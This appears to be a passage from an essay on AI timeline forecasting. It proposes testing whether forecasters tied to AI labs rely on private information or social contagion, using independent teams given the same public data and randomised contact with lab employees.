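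Forecasters can do part of this openly by saying in advance what would change their minds. In November 2025, Greenblatt (2025) doubted Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, but published a timeline of the intermediate events to expect if it was right, so that people could notice in time. After the April revision, a co-author told readers of the AI Futures Project update that good studies of coding uplift would be better evidence than time horizons, and that revenue might help too. In August the group added methods based on both to its model. A forecaster who had only picked up the mood of the people around them would be less likely to name the evidence months before using it.

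### Teams without lab ties

The most direct test would be to give several teams the same public data, allow them no contact with the labs, and have each team produce its own timeline. The data would include published test scores, revenue figures, estimates of computing power and lab surveys, all up to a certain date. If the teams agreed with forecasters who have ties to the labs, public evidence would be enough to explain those forecasters' early dates. If the two groups disagreed, later events would show which had been closer.

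Anyone can enter their own values into the AI Futures Project's model on its website, so researchers could fairly easily compare the two groups input by input. If the teams accepted Kokotajlo's doubling time, for example, but rejected his estimate of how much AI helps programmers today, researchers could look for private information or contagion in that estimate.

The teams should choose their inputs before seeing the resulting dates. Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried to do this in August, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that Lifland had already seen some results and that the group might still have been subconsciously biased. Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

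Researchers could test directly whether social contact with lab employees shifts forecasts. They could randomly assign half of the teams to spend a few evenings with employees who had agreed to reveal nothing confidential, and record the conversations to check. If those teams then forecast earlier dates than the others, and the recordings contained no new facts or arguments, the social contact itself must have moved their forecasts.

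Expertise is the main confounder, since people without lab ties may also know less about AI. Skilled forecasters from fields such as energy or drug development could be trained in AI for a few weeks, but the training material would have to leave out the well-known timelines, and many candidates will have read those. FutureSearch's work on the *AI 2027* models and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels come closest to this test, but neither shielded its forecasters from the influence of people with lab ties. The public data already exist, and a first round with half a dozen teams could probably be finished in a couple of months.
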